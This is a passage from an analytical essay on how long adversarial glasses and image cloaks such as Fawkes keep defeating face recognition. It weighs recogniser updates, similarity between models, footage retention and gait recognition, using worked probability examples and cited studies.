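So even a pattern that is very likely to survive any single update will probably fail at one eventually, which is the basis for the argument that time favours the recogniser.

The changes are unlikely to be independent, however. Successive versions from one supplier may share an architecture and most of their training photographs. Cherepanova and colleagues measured the effect of such similarities by computing cloaks on one recogniser at a time. When the cloaks were computed on one network of the IR type, the four IR networks found the right person in their top 50 in 0.5 to 2.8% of cases, while four networks of the related ResNet type did so in 11.9 to 18.8%. A pattern that fools one model is therefore more likely to fool closely related models.

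In the extreme case, all ten new versions have the same weaknesses, so a pattern that survives the first change survives them all, and it has a 90% chance of doing so. If the versions fall into three groups, with the same weaknesses within each group, the chance is 0.9 cubed, or 73%.

Patterns may also differ in quality. Suppose half of them have a 99% chance of surviving each change and the other half an 81% chance. The average for the first change is still 90%, but the share that survives ten is

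$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81^{10}) \approx 0.51$$

About 88% of these survivors are the better patterns, so a survivor has a 97% chance of getting through an eleventh change. A long record of success would therefore be good evidence that a pattern will keep working, but no one has tested a pattern for long enough. The 35% figure is too pessimistic when some patterns are better than others.

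An operator can reduce the correlation without waiting years by choosing recognisers that differ as much as possible. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace alongside one of their resistant models and took the top result from each. The right person was among these two more often than among MagFace's own top two, because the models made different mistakes. Another arrangement used the resistant model only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened with fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures.

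That second arrangement would save less computation on a street. Everyone in the experiment was in the gallery, so uncertain results were unusual. Most passers-by aren't on a watchlist, so the first recogniser would find no match for nearly all of them, and the system would have to run the second on almost every face.

Using more recognisers also produces more false matches. If each of ten searches has a 1% chance of wrongly matching a person who isn't in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is nearly 10%. One correct match is enough only if someone can tell it from the false ones. An investigator can often do this by looking at the pictures, especially when the accessory is subtle and leaves the face easy for people to recognise. An automatic system would need a stricter threshold, which gives some of the advantage back to the wearer.

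Frequently changing accessories spreads out the risk from old footage but doesn't remove it. If someone is filmed on ten days wearing the same pattern, and it works equally well in all the footage, the 35% figure gives them a 35% chance of staying unidentified on every day and a 65% chance that the operator eventually identifies them on all ten. With a different, independent pattern each day, the operator should identify them on six or seven days, and their chance of staying unidentified on all ten is only about 0.003%. The expected number of days on which they are identified is the same in both cases. One pattern is better for someone who would suffer from a single identification, while many patterns are better for someone who mainly wants to prevent a full record of their movements.

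### Whether anyone searches again

An accessory that works triggers no alert, so an operator may not know that anyone evaded the system. The oblivious trainer doesn't need to know, because a new recogniser improves results for both cloaked and uncloaked people. However, someone still has to run the new recogniser on the old footage to identify people who evaded the earlier one.

How likely that is depends on what the police are looking for. If they search a gallery to name a face in a video of a crime, they know at once if the search fails. They can then try another recogniser, ask another agency or look further down the list of candidates. Patterned glasses may even help the police see why the search failed.

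Investigators who search recorded video for a known person can't tell whether someone they don't find evaded recognition or was never there. To find out, they would have to repeat the search with each new recogniser. An ordinary wearer whom nobody is investigating is probably safe from that, at least while reprocessing large amounts of video remains expensive. Wenger and colleagues also argue that evasion tools are designed for use against an operator who isn't after anyone in particular, and would probably fail against one prepared to hire a private investigator.

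### Slow updates

Cloud services can change quickly. The Fawkes team discovered that Azure had changed only when their cloaked pictures stopped working, and Azure's customers presumably got the benefit without installing anything. Other operators are slower. Many companies and government agencies buy or license a ready-made recogniser, according to Wenger and colleagues, so the supplier has to release a new version and they have to decide to install it. They also usually have to recompute the gallery when they upgrade. Viola–Jones was still the dominant face detector in practice 15 years after its publication, by one account, although better methods existed by then.

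The illustration covers a longer period when recognisers are updated slowly. If a pattern has a 90% chance of surviving each change, it is more likely than not to last through six changes, which take 12 years if an operator replaces the recogniser every two years. The same assumptions that made ten changes look alarming therefore imply that most patterns will keep working for longer than the glasses they are printed on will last.

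Evaders can also be slow to adapt. Fawkes has had no update since May 2022, when it had passed 840,000 downloads, yet people could still download it in early 2026. Its users need to know whether a recogniser with a large gallery could match a cloaked picture to a new photograph. The test BGR suggests, asking a chatbot whether the cloaked and original pictures show the same person, wouldn't show that. Wearers of accessories have the same difficulty, because glasses look the same after they stop fooling recognisers.

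### How long the footage lasts

The argument doesn't apply to footage that has been deleted. Suppose the operator deletes video after 30 days and replaces the recogniser every two years, and each new recogniser has a 10% chance of defeating the pattern. The chance of a replacement within those 30 days is about 4%, so the risk from later recognisers is about 0.4%, compared with 65% if the operator keeps the footage for 20 years. A short, enforced retention period would protect the wearer far better than a modest improvement in the pattern.

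But such an average doesn't reflect the recordings that matter most, because police have good reason to keep video of a crime or a disputed protest long after they delete the rest. Some countries, such as India, set no specific limit for police face recognition.

Operators may also add camera images to the gallery. Wenger and colleagues report that US border authorities add photographs of foreign travellers, taken on arrival, to a larger government database. If an officer has confirmed the wearer's identity, a photograph taken in patterned glasses could be stored there under the right name. Its misleading embedding might harm the gallery, though according to the survey nobody had designed an accessory to exploit this. The stored photograph could also make the glasses useless to the wearer, because if they wore the same pair again, the pattern would probably push the new embedding towards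 the stored one and help the system recognise them.

A new recogniser can process a past sighting again only if the operator has kept the image, so what operators store matters as well as how long they store it. If a system stores only the embedding of each passing face, the pattern has already affected that embedding, and a later model has no picture to process. A promise to delete "biometric data" but keep the video would do much less to protect someone who had evaded recognition that day.

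Some people need protection only briefly. A journalist meeting a source may need to go unidentified only until the article appears, and a shopper may want to avoid alerts from a store's camera that afternoon. Someone whose presence at a demonstration could lead to prosecution many years later also needs protection from recognisers that nobody has built yet.

### Recognition by body and gait

An operator doesn't have to overcome the pattern on a face if other features identify the wearer. Wei and colleagues point out that recognition in surveillance video can also use body shape, *gait* (the way a person walks) and other behaviour such as hand movements.

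Gait recognition typically compares the changing outline of the body over several steps. A related technique, person re-identification, compares clothing and build to follow a person from one camera to the next. Neither has to identify anyone by itself. If one camera films a man's bare face before he puts on his glasses, and the software follows his coat across the next five cameras, the glasses don't stop the system from identifying him on any of them.

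Gait can also make an ordinary face search easier. Suppose a recording shows a masked woman leaving a square, and the police have video of 10,000 people who might be her. A gait program that wrongly accepts one stranger in 100 would narrow these to about 100. Adding strangers to the gallery made the snoods much more effective, so removing most of them should make the snoods less effective. Even a crude second clue could recover much of the accuracy lost to the accessory.

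These methods also have weaknesses. A coat is easy to change, and shoes, injuries or a heavy bag can alter the way someone walks. A single photograph doesn't record gait, and a dense crowd may hide too much of the body. But people who want to avoid such matching would have to disguise more than their faces, since wearing a new pair of patterned glasses each day would not change their walk.

Here too, the operator has the advantage of acting after the wearer. Video recorded for face recognition usually shows the rest of the body, so an operator who adds gait matching years later can apply it to stored footage, even if the glasses still defeat every face recogniser.
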